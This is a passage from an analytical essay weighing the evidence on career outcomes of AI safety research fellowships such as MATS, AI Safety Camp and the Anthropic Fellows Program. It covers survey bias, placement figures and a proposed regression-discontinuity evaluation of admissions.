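"Schooling" also covers several things. In an earlier draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2015) called the same kind of help mentoring, and speculated that it worked by introducing founders to a network of mentors and making them answer to something like a board. A research fellowship provides similar help through mentors' contacts and regular meetings where someone asks what a fellow has done since last week. A fellow can get both without learning much about research.

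Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee say the result applies best to accelerators that attract young, early-stage businesses. That is encouraging for alignment fellowships, whose participants are often new to the field. But a company's performance is very different from a person's ability to do research, and this is probably the weakest of the analogies here.

### From two years to twelve weeks

Of these programs, the Associate Training Program was the most like an alignment fellowship in what it offered. It was hard to get into, paired newcomers with experienced researchers, and put them among talented peers. It was also similar in size, with 229 associates at its peak in 1973 compared with 120 fellows at MATS in summer 2026.

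The NIH program was also far longer. Two years at 40 hours a week comes to about 4,000 hours, more than eight times as much as twelve weeks at MATS. If the benefit were proportional to time, twelve weeks would raise a person's career publications by about 6% rather than 49%, but there's no particular reason to think it is. The first few weeks might matter most, if what people need is an introduction to the field and someone to vouch for them. Or a few months might achieve almost nothing, if people have to see a project through to publication before they learn much. The 12 NIH associates who left within a year had careers similar to those of non-attendees, but 12 people are far too few to settle the question.

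Without the program, many of the Yellow Berets would have become ordinary doctors, whereas most people who apply to alignment fellowships are already trying to enter the field. In that respect they are more like the NIH's postdoctoral applicants, for whom winning funding made only a modest difference. Hanna is somewhere in between, since she is keen on alignment but could return to a good career in software.

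After their training, the associates could also join an established profession. American medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005, and the NIH offered large grants to people who wanted to run a laboratory. Alignment is growing too, but it has far fewer positions and no comparable path from a first fellowship to a permanent job. Employers also have less of a track record to judge by, so they may rely more on a fellowship's name, and prestige could account for a larger share of the fellowship's effect than it did in medicine.

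Fellows who take a long extension and end up with more than a year of supervised research have the experience most like that of the NIH's fellows. They may well gain more than fellows who leave after twelve weeks. But comparing the two groups would have the same problem as the third year at the NIH, because the fellows who stay longest are likely to be those who were already doing well.

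## What happens to people who complete alignment research fellowships?

Most of the fellowship alumni who have been traced are still working on AI safety, and most have published something. Programmes report placement rates of about 60% to 90%, but some of these rates cover only people who answered a survey, others may include PhD students, and Anthropic's main figure is the share of its fellows that it hired itself. An outside assessment of a part-time programme for less experienced people tried to count only new researchers and estimated that they made up 5 to 10% of participants.

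### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those surveyed. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment in a job, in an internship or as independent researchers.

The 78% of respondents who were working on alignment amount to 56 people. Another 85 people didn't reply, so the true share was between 36%, if none of them were working on alignment, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. If half of them were, the share would be 63%, which seems a more reasonable guess than 78%, since people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

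The 78% also combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment or control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Respondents classified themselves, and independent research can mean anything from a funded year on a clear agenda to unpaid reading between job applications. One alumnus described it as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Counting only jobs and internships, the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

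About 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the fellowship had contributed to these applications, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. Only 8% said it had made no contribution.

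Only one of the 72 survey respondents worked on AI capabilities, so the survey offers little support for the worry that safety fellowships end up training staff for the companies racing to build more powerful AI. Two more alumni of the same programmes reported such work after MATS had closed its analysis. According to MATS, two of these three people worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work. However, alumni who had moved into capabilities might well have preferred not to tell a safety programme.

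68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers share a lot of alignment work. Some of those posts are serious research, but anyone can write one, so the 68% can't be compared with a rate of peer-reviewed papers.

MATS also reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is presumably 78% of those who had published, or about 38 people, because only 68% of all respondents had published anything. MATS doesn't say how many gave each answer, which matters because someone who answered "possibly" may think the publication would probably have happened anyway. Fewer respondents made stronger claims: 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it had made the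 work much better.

Meeting people was one of the main benefits. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS. Eighty-two per cent called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. A few alumni reported drawbacks. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another came away feeling that they had no place in the field. MATS found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already strongly committed to this kind of work.

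### MATS's later figures

In 2024, MATS said it was separately looking up where every former fellow worked and would publish the results, which would have solved the problem of the missing replies. It doesn't seem to have published the full analysis, and in 2026 it was still preparing an updated one.

Since then, MATS has mostly published single percentages. When it announced its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. By August 2026, its home page gave the 80% for "alumni" in general, next to a total of more than 527 researchers trained. A reader could easily conclude that over 420 alumni were working in the field, although the earlier announcement had left out everyone who graduated in 2025 or later. MATS's most recent figure is 75%, for alumni from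 before 2026. The drop may only mean that newer alumni have had less time to find work.

For its extension in spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied to continue their research. Within five months of finishing the extension, according to MATS, 61% of the fellows were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded.

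The 33% doing independent research, the 22% on PhDs and the 6% at safety organisations add up to the 61% reported as working full-time on AI safety, so MATS may have counted all three groups. That would be defensible, since a PhD student can do excellent alignment research, but an applicant who reads the figure will probably assume that most fellows have jobs. Five months is also a short time to find a job, and some of those without one may well have been hired later.

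MATS has better evidence on publications, because it tracked them instead of asking alumni. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts the fellows in each cohort who have at least one tracked publication. The cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to refer to extensions, which allows a rough comparison:

| Cohort | Fellows without an extension who published | Fellows with an extension who published |
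|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Across these four cohorts, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had published. Only 12 of 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had published, but they had about six months to do so, compared with about two years for the sixth cohort. A lower raw rate in a later cohort is therefore not a sign that MATS is getting worse.

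In every cohort, fellows who took an extension were more likely to publish, but MATS had selected them a second time, based partly on their research plans, so the extra months may not explain the difference. The table doesn't show how good the work was. Fellows who took the fifth cohort's extension averaged 46 citations each, but the median fellow had one publication, so a few widely cited papers probably account for most of the citations.

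MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. Its unsigned analysis covers 106 of the 123 people who replied and does not give a response rate. The employment figures are too inconsistent to use. In the text, the share working at AI safety organisations ranges from 50% to somewhat over 80%, depending on the cohort, but in the table it ranges from 83% to 100%. The table also places 94% of one group at safety organisations and 100% of the same group at frontier labs, which is hard to believe even if the categories overlap.

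The text and table also seem inconsistent about how the fellowship helped. According to the text, alumni mainly named professional connections and a stronger CV, and named skills less often. In the table, 32 people named increased skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The text might be referring to the last three combined, which do outnumber skill. If the table is right, about as many alumni credit MATS with making them look better to employers as with making them better at research. The distinction matters because the Dutch grants for young scientists seem to have helped people's careers without visibly improving their research.

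### AI Safety Camp and the cost of a new researcher

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which small teams work on a research project. It has much less money than MATS and takes less experienced people. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research, a research firm, to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. This is more ambitious than calculating a placement rate, which includes people who would have become researchers anyway.

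Arb surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 of 249 replied, so it also looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp, whether or not they had answered the survey. Twenty-one of them had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it. Arb then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight of the 101, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction after attending. Arb estimated 5 to 10% for future camps, with 70% confidence.

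This is a rough way of finding the people whose careers the camp changed. Arb's method would exclude an experienced machine-learning researcher who moved into alignment because of the camp, and include a beginner who would have done so anyway. One publication also doesn't show that someone became a researcher, and Arb did not try to judge the quality of the work. Even if Arb classified all 101 people correctly, a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

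Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb thought the 7.9% estimate was more reasonable than either 17% or 1.6%, and it probably is, because it doesn't depend on who chose to answer.

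To estimate the cost of each new researcher, Arb assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed annual budgets:

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's summary gives the two middle figures, $12,000 to $30,000, but the highest figure is ten times the lowest. At the survey's lowest rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. The lower budget also pays for little more than organising the camp, and people who attend with less support may be less likely to become researchers.

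Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work. The fund's grants for individuals to build their skills averaged $53,000 for a year. Arb generously assumed that every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, and the camp was still cheaper in three of the four cases.

The comparison makes the camp look cheaper than it is, because the camp's cost per researcher leaves out whatever other people spend afterwards. A grant pays for a year of full-time study, while someone who has just finished the camp may still need a doctorate, another fellowship or one of those same grants before anyone would hire them. Arb notes that programmes at different stages complement each other, so a funder can't just choose the cheaper one.

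The organisers paid for the assessment, as Arb says at the top. Two of Arb's founders are also on the organisers' list of what camp alumni went on to do, which Arb reproduces, and Arb names one of its own co-founders as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Still, Arb published the 1.6% figure and warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it.

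Critics argued that evaluators rarely say anything very negative about a client, even if nobody has tried to influence them. The organisers replied that they had made a one-off payment, asked for an honest evaluation, and did not expect to hire Arb again. They also said that the lead evaluator had no connection with the camp. These are reasons to trust the assessment somewhat more, but deciding which eight people had "plausibly" changed direction took a lot of judgement, and even a well-meaning evaluator could have judged generously.

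Another criticism was that counting researchers is the wrong approach because a few people do most of the valuable work. One critic also noted that very few of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later. The organisers answered, reasonably for a programme aimed at beginners, that papers were never the camp's main aim, that the list left out alumni's later papers, and that the camp deliberately takes people whom more selective programmes miss.

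The most serious objection is that the rate from earlier camps may be a poor basis for predicting what a new camp would cost per researcher. The 101 people attended before the organisers changed the format so that less established researchers could propose and lead projects. A grantmaker who reviewed the later proposals thought their leaders were markedly weaker than in previous years.

### Tracing the alumni of nine fellowships

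In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended or were still attending one of nine fellowships. The fellowships included MATS, Pivotal and ERA, several in governance, and one in journalism. About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits.

Clay warns against relying on the 80% figure, which came from a quick analysis. AI tools extracted the data, and Clay judged who counted without a formal definition. Several commenters were surprised that the figure was so high. The true share is probably lower, because the dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and an engineer who returned to ordinary software work has less reason to mention it than someone applying for alignment jobs.

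Clay estimated that about 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs in roles outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This is a larger share than the MATS survey found working on capabilities (one respondent), but the figures aren't directly comparable because a role outside a safety team doesn't necessarily involve making models more capable.

The data on repeat fellowships are more reliable, since they require less judgement about what counts as AI safety. Clay found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one after the fellowship that brought them into the dataset. That second figure was 20% at ERA (17 of 84 people), 7% at MATS (15 of 218) and zero at the two smallest fellowships, which had 33 people between them. ERA may therefore be an earlier step for many people than its selectiveness suggests.

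Clay thought it inefficient that so many people did a second fellowship. It may not be, because some people need six months of support to change careers and others need three. But second fellowships make placement rates harder to interpret. Someone who finishes one fellowship and starts another is arguably working in AI safety, so the first programme could count them as a success before any employer has hired them.

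Two programmes count Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, among their successes. MATS quotes one of Apollo's founders on its home page as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The list that Arb reproduces credits AI Safety Camp with two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees. Both programmes may have been necessary, but adding their successes together would count Apollo twice.

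### When a laboratory hires its own fellows

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to spend four months on safety research with mentors from Anthropic. When the program launched, Anthropic said that fellows would not be its employees and that it aimed for each to produce a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. In 2026, Anthropic reported that over 65% of fellows had published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety.

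The publication rate was higher at first. A posting by Anthropic says over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, this was the first cohort, which had 10 to 15 people and lasted six months. In a group that small, one more fellow producing a paper can raise the rate by seven to ten percentage points. Later fellows have had two months less, and the most recent may still be writing up their results, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the fellowship has become less productive.

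Unlike MATS's placement rate, the 35% is similar to the share of a company's interns who get and accept a permanent offer. Anthropic selects the fellows, provides their mentors and projects, and then decides which of them to employ. The figure therefore depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire as well as on how good the fellows are. If 30 fellows in a cohort of 40 would make good employees, Anthropic could hire 35% of the cohort with 14 vacancies and 70% with 28.

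Alumni of a general programme mostly have to persuade an employer that did not choose them for the programme, so its placement rate is better evidence that other organisations value them. But a general programme also has more ways to succeed, because alumni can count as placed if they join any of dozens of organisations, do a PhD or, on some definitions, work independently. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Anthropic's 35% and MATS's 75% that MATS is twice as effective. Anthropic says it has also helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, but gives no number, so its overall placement rate could be much higher than 35%.

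In one respect, being hired by Anthropic is stronger evidence of a fellow's ability than being hired elsewhere. The mentors have watched the fellow work for four months and know things an interview wouldn't reveal, such as whether the fellow notices mistakes or gives up on a bad idea in time. An outside employer may have little more than a CV that lists a well-known fellowship. But the mentors are judging who would do well at Anthropic, and those may not be the people who would do the best alignment research.

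In practice, the difference is not sharp. According to MATS, its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several safety organisations. A fellow hired by their mentor's employer is more like an Anthropic fellow hired by Anthropic than like an ordinary applicant. MATS could show how common this is by reporting how many alumni joined their own mentor's organisation.

Other programmes have published less. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the five-month Astra fellowship. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles, at employers such as OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The figure covers only that cohort, which has had longer to find work than later ones.

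LASR Labs, a research programme in London, has told applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it hasn't published a report explaining the figure, which could include people who took a six-month contract and then left. SPAR says most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints, but this is a rate for projects rather than people. Covarrubias and Topaz add that past participants have published at leading machine-learning conferences and found jobs in AI safety, but don't say how many. ERA doesn't seem to have published a placement rate.

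### The figures side by side

The denominator is the group that each percentage is a share of. "Tracked" means that someone looked participants up instead of relying on a survey.

| Programme | Outcome | Definition | Denominator | Response rate | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 78% in alignment work | Job, internship or independent research, as described by alumni | 72 respondents | 46% | 2024 |
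| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time on AI safety | Within five months; may include PhDs and independent research | Extension fellows (36 accepted) | Unclear | 2024 |
| MATS, alumni from before 2026 | 75% in the field | Work in alignment, transparency or security | Number not given | Not given | 2026 |
| MATS, fifth to eighth cohorts | 69% published | At least one tracked publication | 295 fellows | Tracked | 2026 |
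| AI Safety Camp | 7.9% became researchers | First publication after the camp, no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 101 participants | Tracked | 2024 |
| Nine fellowships | About 80% in AI safety | Clay's judgement, no formal definition | 647 LinkedIn profiles, some of current fellows | Tracked | Undated |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% hired by Anthropic | Full-time work on AI safety at Anthropic | Past cohorts, number not given | Not given | 2026 |
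| Anthropic Fellows | Over 65% published | Published work from the fellowship | More than 200 fellows | Not given | 2026 |
| Astra | Over 80% in AI safety | Full-time role | First cohort, number not given | Not given | 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 90% in AI safety or security | "Gone on to work" in the field | Number not given | Not given | 2026 |

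## How much of the outcome is the programme's doing?

Nobody knows how many of these fellows would have been working on AI safety anyway. The programmes hold records that could help answer this, because they assess thousands of applicants and reject most of them. But the 2026 audit of 17 programmes found that none had published what happened to the applicants they rejected. A single fellowship is probably too small to learn much from its own records, so several would have to combine theirs.

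### An audit of 17 programmes

The auditor was an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, which included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, SPAR, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The auditor used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked each figure against the relevant programme's website.

| What a programme could publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
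|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside its main figure | 2 |

The audit covers only what programmes had made public, and some may have unpublished evidence. Even so, this is very little evidence for a field that had spent at least $70 million on these programmes, by the auditor's count. Kairos raised $50 million after its "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

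Some of the most impressive figures appeared in documents meant to attract applicants or money. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, reported that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) had been successful, but it published this figure only in an appeal for donations. The auditor also thought the best-funded programmes shared the fewest details, whereas AI Safety Camp, which has little money, had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full.

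Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, offered a different explanation. He said AI Safety Camp had struggled to raise money and needed an assessment to persuade funders, while richer programmes had less reason to commission one. He added that MATS has the most money of any of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data. This is a fair defence, but it also suggests that funders have made large grants without asking for a public evaluation.

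### When selection looks like success

The auditor's most serious charge is that a fellowship may be crediting its training with results that come from selection. If a fellowship chose the best 120 of 2,200 applicants but gave them no training or other support, most of them might still be working on AI safety eighteen months later.

The auditor's main evidence is the 30% of surveyed MATS alumni who would have taken part without a stipend. But someone willing to work unpaid can still fail to find a job, and some of the other 70% may have been just as keen but unable to afford a summer without pay. The 30% is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure how many would have entered the field anyway. Clay, who traced the alumni of nine fellowships, called that number "The Golden Egg" and asked for someone to work it out, but the auditor found nobody who had.

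A fellowship can be useful just for selecting people, even if it teaches them nothing. An employer with no time to read 500 applications may benefit if a fellowship has already picked out 120 good people. A placement rate doesn't measure the time this saves the employer. Asking hiring managers how long it would have taken them to find the same person would give at least a rough estimate.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

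The auditor proposed using regression discontinuity, the method that researchers have applied to NIH fellowships and Dutch research grants. Suppose a fellowship scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone who gets 70 or more. Hanna, the software engineer, scores 71. The organisers could estimate the fellowship's effect on people like her in five steps:

1. Define success and publish the definition before anyone sees the results. The auditor suggested working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admissions decision, with publications as a second measure.
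2. Take the original scores of everyone who got between 60 and 80.
3. Look up what each person is doing now. Whoever decides which jobs count should not know who got in.
4. Plot the share working in the field against the score, and fit one line to the people below 70 and another to the people above it. The gap between the two lines at 70 is the effect of crossing the admission line.
5. Correct for people who turned down a place, or who missed out and got in later.

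In a hypothetical programme with an admission cutoff of 70, the share of rejected applicants in the field rises from 40% at a score of 60 to 50% just below 70. Among admitted applicants, it rises from 62% at 70 to 72% at 80. If applicants are spread evenly across these scores, 45% of the rejected group and 67% of the admitted group are in the field, a difference of 22 percentage points. The jump at the cutoff is only 12 points, from 50% to 62%. The other 10 points arise because applicants with higher scores are more likely to be in the field anyway.

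Now suppose 90% of people just above the line attended, and 15% of those just below it got in on a later attempt. Crossing the line then raised the chance of attending by 75 points, so the estimated effect of attending is 12 ÷ 0.75, or 16 points.

The organisers should also check whether reviewers adjusted the scores. If far more people scored 70 than 69, reviewers may have been rounding up their favourites, who could differ from the near-miss applicants in ways that affect the outcome. Comparing the two groups' degrees and earlier publications would be another check.

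Someone who had worked on admissions for ML4Good objected that the admissions cutoff isn't always arbitrary. A bootcamp with room for 25 people might take only 15 because nobody else met its standard. The method can still work in that case, because it needs people just above and just below the cutoff to be similar, however the cutoff was chosen. The same person expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

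The study would be cheap because much of the outcome data is on LinkedIn and in lists of published papers. But the organisers couldn't reuse the application records automatically, since people had supplied them for an admissions decision. The auditor thought a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should analyse the data without names. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent. Kairos is also building a database, Talent Commons, to share information about participants and job applicants with their consent.

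### Sixty people are too few

For two groups of equal size, where half of the comparison group enters the field, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With 60 in each, this comes to 0.26, or 26 percentage points. With 500 in each, it is about 9.

Regression discontinuity needs more people because it has to estimate how success rises with the score as well as how far it jumps. If applicants are spread evenly across the scores near the line, and straight lines fit the data, the method needs about four times as many people to be equally precise. With the same number of people, it can detect only gaps that are twice as large:

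| People on each side | Simple comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points | 51 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 18 points |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 9 points |

On this approximation, a regression discontinuity with 60 people on each side could fail to detect a fellowship's effect even if it raised the share entering the field from 50% to 100%. Those 60 people must also all be near the admission cutoff. ARENA admits around 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, so either would have to combine many rounds to get close to 60.

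The auditor therefore recommended pooling data from several programmes. If a fifth of the 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish research fellowships in 2026 had scored close to the admission cutoff, a study of every programme could compare 400 to 500 admitted people with a similar number who were narrowly rejected. That would be enough to detect a large effect, and a few more years of data would be enough to detect a moderate one.

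Pooling would also show when an applicant rejected by one programme had attended another. This could be common, since more than a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done at least one other fellowship. The main drawback is that a pooled study estimates an average. If one fellowship helped people a great deal and another not at all, the study might report a modest benefit for both.

One commenter on the audit worried that a small study could do harm if people took its failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. Another replied that an imprecise estimate can still help with decisions. Both are right. Suppose a pooled study with 500 people in each group estimated an effect of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 23. That would show that fellowships are very unlikely to raise the share of marginal applicants entering the field by 40 points, but it wouldn't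 show that they work at all.

### How noisy is selection?

If there are too few people for a regression discontinuity, the auditor can instead compare admitted fellows directly with applicants who narrowly missed out. This comparison is fair only if small differences in score hardly predict who will succeed, so that admission was partly luck.

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Lawrence Chan, 2023) gives several reasons why selection can be unreliable. Application forms contain little information, and reviewers spend little time on them. Reviewers in the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI doctorate are expected to spend about ten minutes on each. Research taste is especially hard to assess because nearly everyone starts out with badly thought-out ideas. OpenAI turned Chan down for internships two years in a row without an interview, and Chan later worked on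 evaluations at the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who led that work, had earlier got into a machine-learning bootcamp despite probably missing its usual standard on the coding test.

These stories are about people who succeeded in the end. People who were rejected, gave up and would have been poor researchers anyway are unlikely to have sent Chan theirs, so we can't tell from these cases how often reviewers are wrong.

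Chan also reports ratings by an anonymous senior researcher, which the auditor used as evidence that selection is noisy. The researcher listed 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety, guessed how promising each had seemed at their first meeting, and rated how promising they seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the ratings moved by only 0.05 on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. Most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8, so a change of one standard deviation could move someone from the bottom of the group to the middle. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

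The researcher recalled the first impressions after learning how people had turned out, which probably made the impressions seem more accurate than they were. But each impression came from a single meeting, and a fellowship that uses work samples and interviews may judge applicants more accurately.

Yale's effective altruism group tested its judgement of applicants more systematically. It scored applicants to its discussion fellowship after an interview, and later ranked the fellows by how involved they had become, from dropping out to becoming the group's president. In four cohorts, the correlations between interview score and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group withdrew its earlier advice to be selective and decided to admit everyone who met a basic standard.

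Critics pointed out that the group had studied only the people it admitted. Interview scores could be useful for choosing among all applicants and still not predict who does best among those admitted. Similarly, height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to prefer tall players. A short player who reaches the top league must be exceptionally good at something else, which hides the advantage of being tall.

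The organisers replied that in two of the four rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so there was less room for this problem. That helps their case, but the cohorts were tiny, and their combined confidence intervals allow for a correlation anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.3. The fellowship was also an introduction to effective altruism rather than training in alignment research. The result gives organisers good reason to doubt their own interviews, but it doesn't show that selection for research fellowships is random.

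### What MATS's selection data show

The most relevant evidence is a set of analyses of MATS's admissions, dated 10 May 2026. They are unsigned and published on a separate website from MATS's own, and some of the wording suggests that an AI model wrote at least part of them. They probably come from within MATS, since they use anonymised applications and mentors' ratings that an outsider would be unlikely to have, but they deserve less trust than a signed report.

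MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings of them. Application features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The accompanying text gives the figure as "<25%", which is wrong for the eighth and ninth cohorts.

The real predictive power is probably lower than any of these figures. The regressions covered only 55 to 67 fellows and appear to have used five features for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. In samples of that size, the same number of random variables would on average appear to explain 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. MATS concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

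The basketball problem applies here too, because only fellows have mentors to rate them. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* shows how much difference this can make. For summer 2026, AI models graded applications to the main technical track against a rubric and gave each a combined score. Across the whole pool, an applicant whom a mentor later wanted had a higher score than one whom no mentor wanted 82% of the time. Among those who had passed the score threshold, this fell to 68%, where chance would give 50%.

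Even the 82% partly reflects the threshold, since mentors rarely saw anyone below it. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no relation between the scores and results on an outside work test. This is also weak evidence, because it covers only 87 people from a highly selected group.

Scores probably help to separate weak applicants from strong ones, but are much less useful for choosing between two strong ones. That supports comparing fellows who scored just above the cutoff with applicants who scored just below it. Comparing all 120 fellows with all 2,000 or so rejected applicants would bring back most of the selection effect.

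### The wrong line

The MATS data also have a problem that the auditor didn't discuss. A regression discontinuity needs a threshold that changes people's chances of attending. In 2026, about 600 applicants passed MATS's score threshold, but they then had to apply to particular mentors, who, according to MATS, ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of the 600. Applicants who barely passed therefore had about the same near-zero chance of a place as those who barely failed, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show the fellowship's effect.

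Each mentor's list had its own cutoff, between the last person to get an offer and the first who didn't. The real near misses were the roughly 63 people MATS put on waiting lists. A study could align all the lists at the last offer and compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it. But with around 100 mentors, each list is short, and someone who narrowly missed a place with one mentor may have been accepted by another.

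If MATS compared all 120 people who got offers with the 63 on waiting lists, one round would be enough to detect a difference in outcomes of about 22 percentage points or more. The comparison is worth doing, and three or four rounds would give a useful answer. It would still overstate the programme's effect if mentors could recognise future researchers from interviews and work tests, and a study of application scores wouldn't capture that ability.

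### MATS's case against waiting for proof

Kidd's main reply to the auditor was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and many might well have entered the field eventually. MATS pays less than a full-time job at a safety organisation and is less prestigious, so people with a better offer would presumably take it. In an earlier discussion of AI Safety Camp's assessment, a defender of MATS similarly argued that without such a programme, a junior researcher would have to find a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a potential mentor replied to their emails.

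Some evidence supports the claim about speed. In the 2024 alumni survey, 14% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and another 10% said by more than six. Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus thought MATS had probably brought Timaeus's research agenda forward by more than a year. These are again participants' own guesses. Someone's decision to accept a place suggests it was their best option at the time, but doesn't show how much better it was than the next one.

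The auditor replied that speed would be easier to study, because the date someone starts their first job in the field is often public. An evaluator could plot the share of fellows and near misses working in the field each month. The area between the two curves would be the working time gained. If the fellows stayed 12 percentage points ahead for eighteen months and the near misses then caught up, the gain would be about two months of work per fellow.

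Kidd also argued that experimenting on admissions would have significant drawbacks. MATS's mentors are volunteers, and Kidd described them as its main clients, rather than the fellows. The best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants, and good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows. Kidd expects AI as capable as humans within a few years, so giving a leading mentor a weaker fellow for even one summer could be a serious loss. The most valuable results, such as new organisations and influential research, take six to eighteen months to appear, and MATS has chosen its next fellows by then.

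This is a strong argument against interfering with admissions. It is much weaker against looking up past applicants, as the auditor pointed out, because no mentor would have to take anyone they didn't want. MATS also wouldn't have to wait for results from people who applied in 2023 or 2024.

Kidd also argued that funders already know more than the public does. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. Its staff have sounded convinced that talent programmes work. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, by one of its grantmakers, describes surprise at the high returns "after digging into the numbers". *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by another, cites the team's own surveys as evidence that past programmes had large effects on people who now work in the field.

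Kidd would welcome a capable independent evaluator but thinks one would be hard to find. The programmes aim to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that risk directly, and simpler measures can mislead. People in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of its best-known techniques, has made AI safer, so judging a programme's research takes specialist knowledge that a general evaluator may lack.

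That's a good reason to involve alignment researchers in judging the quality of the work, but an ordinary evaluator could find out whether someone has a job in the field. The unpublished investigations may be excellent, but outsiders can't check whether they used a comparison group. If the surveys mainly asked people what had influenced them, they share the weakness of the programmes' own surveys. Grantmakers also have a different task, since they need only decide whether a grant is better than the alternatives. Coefficient Giving has noticed that applicants for its career grants track their outcomes in very different ways, and is considering a project to set clearer standards.

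### The applicants who matter most

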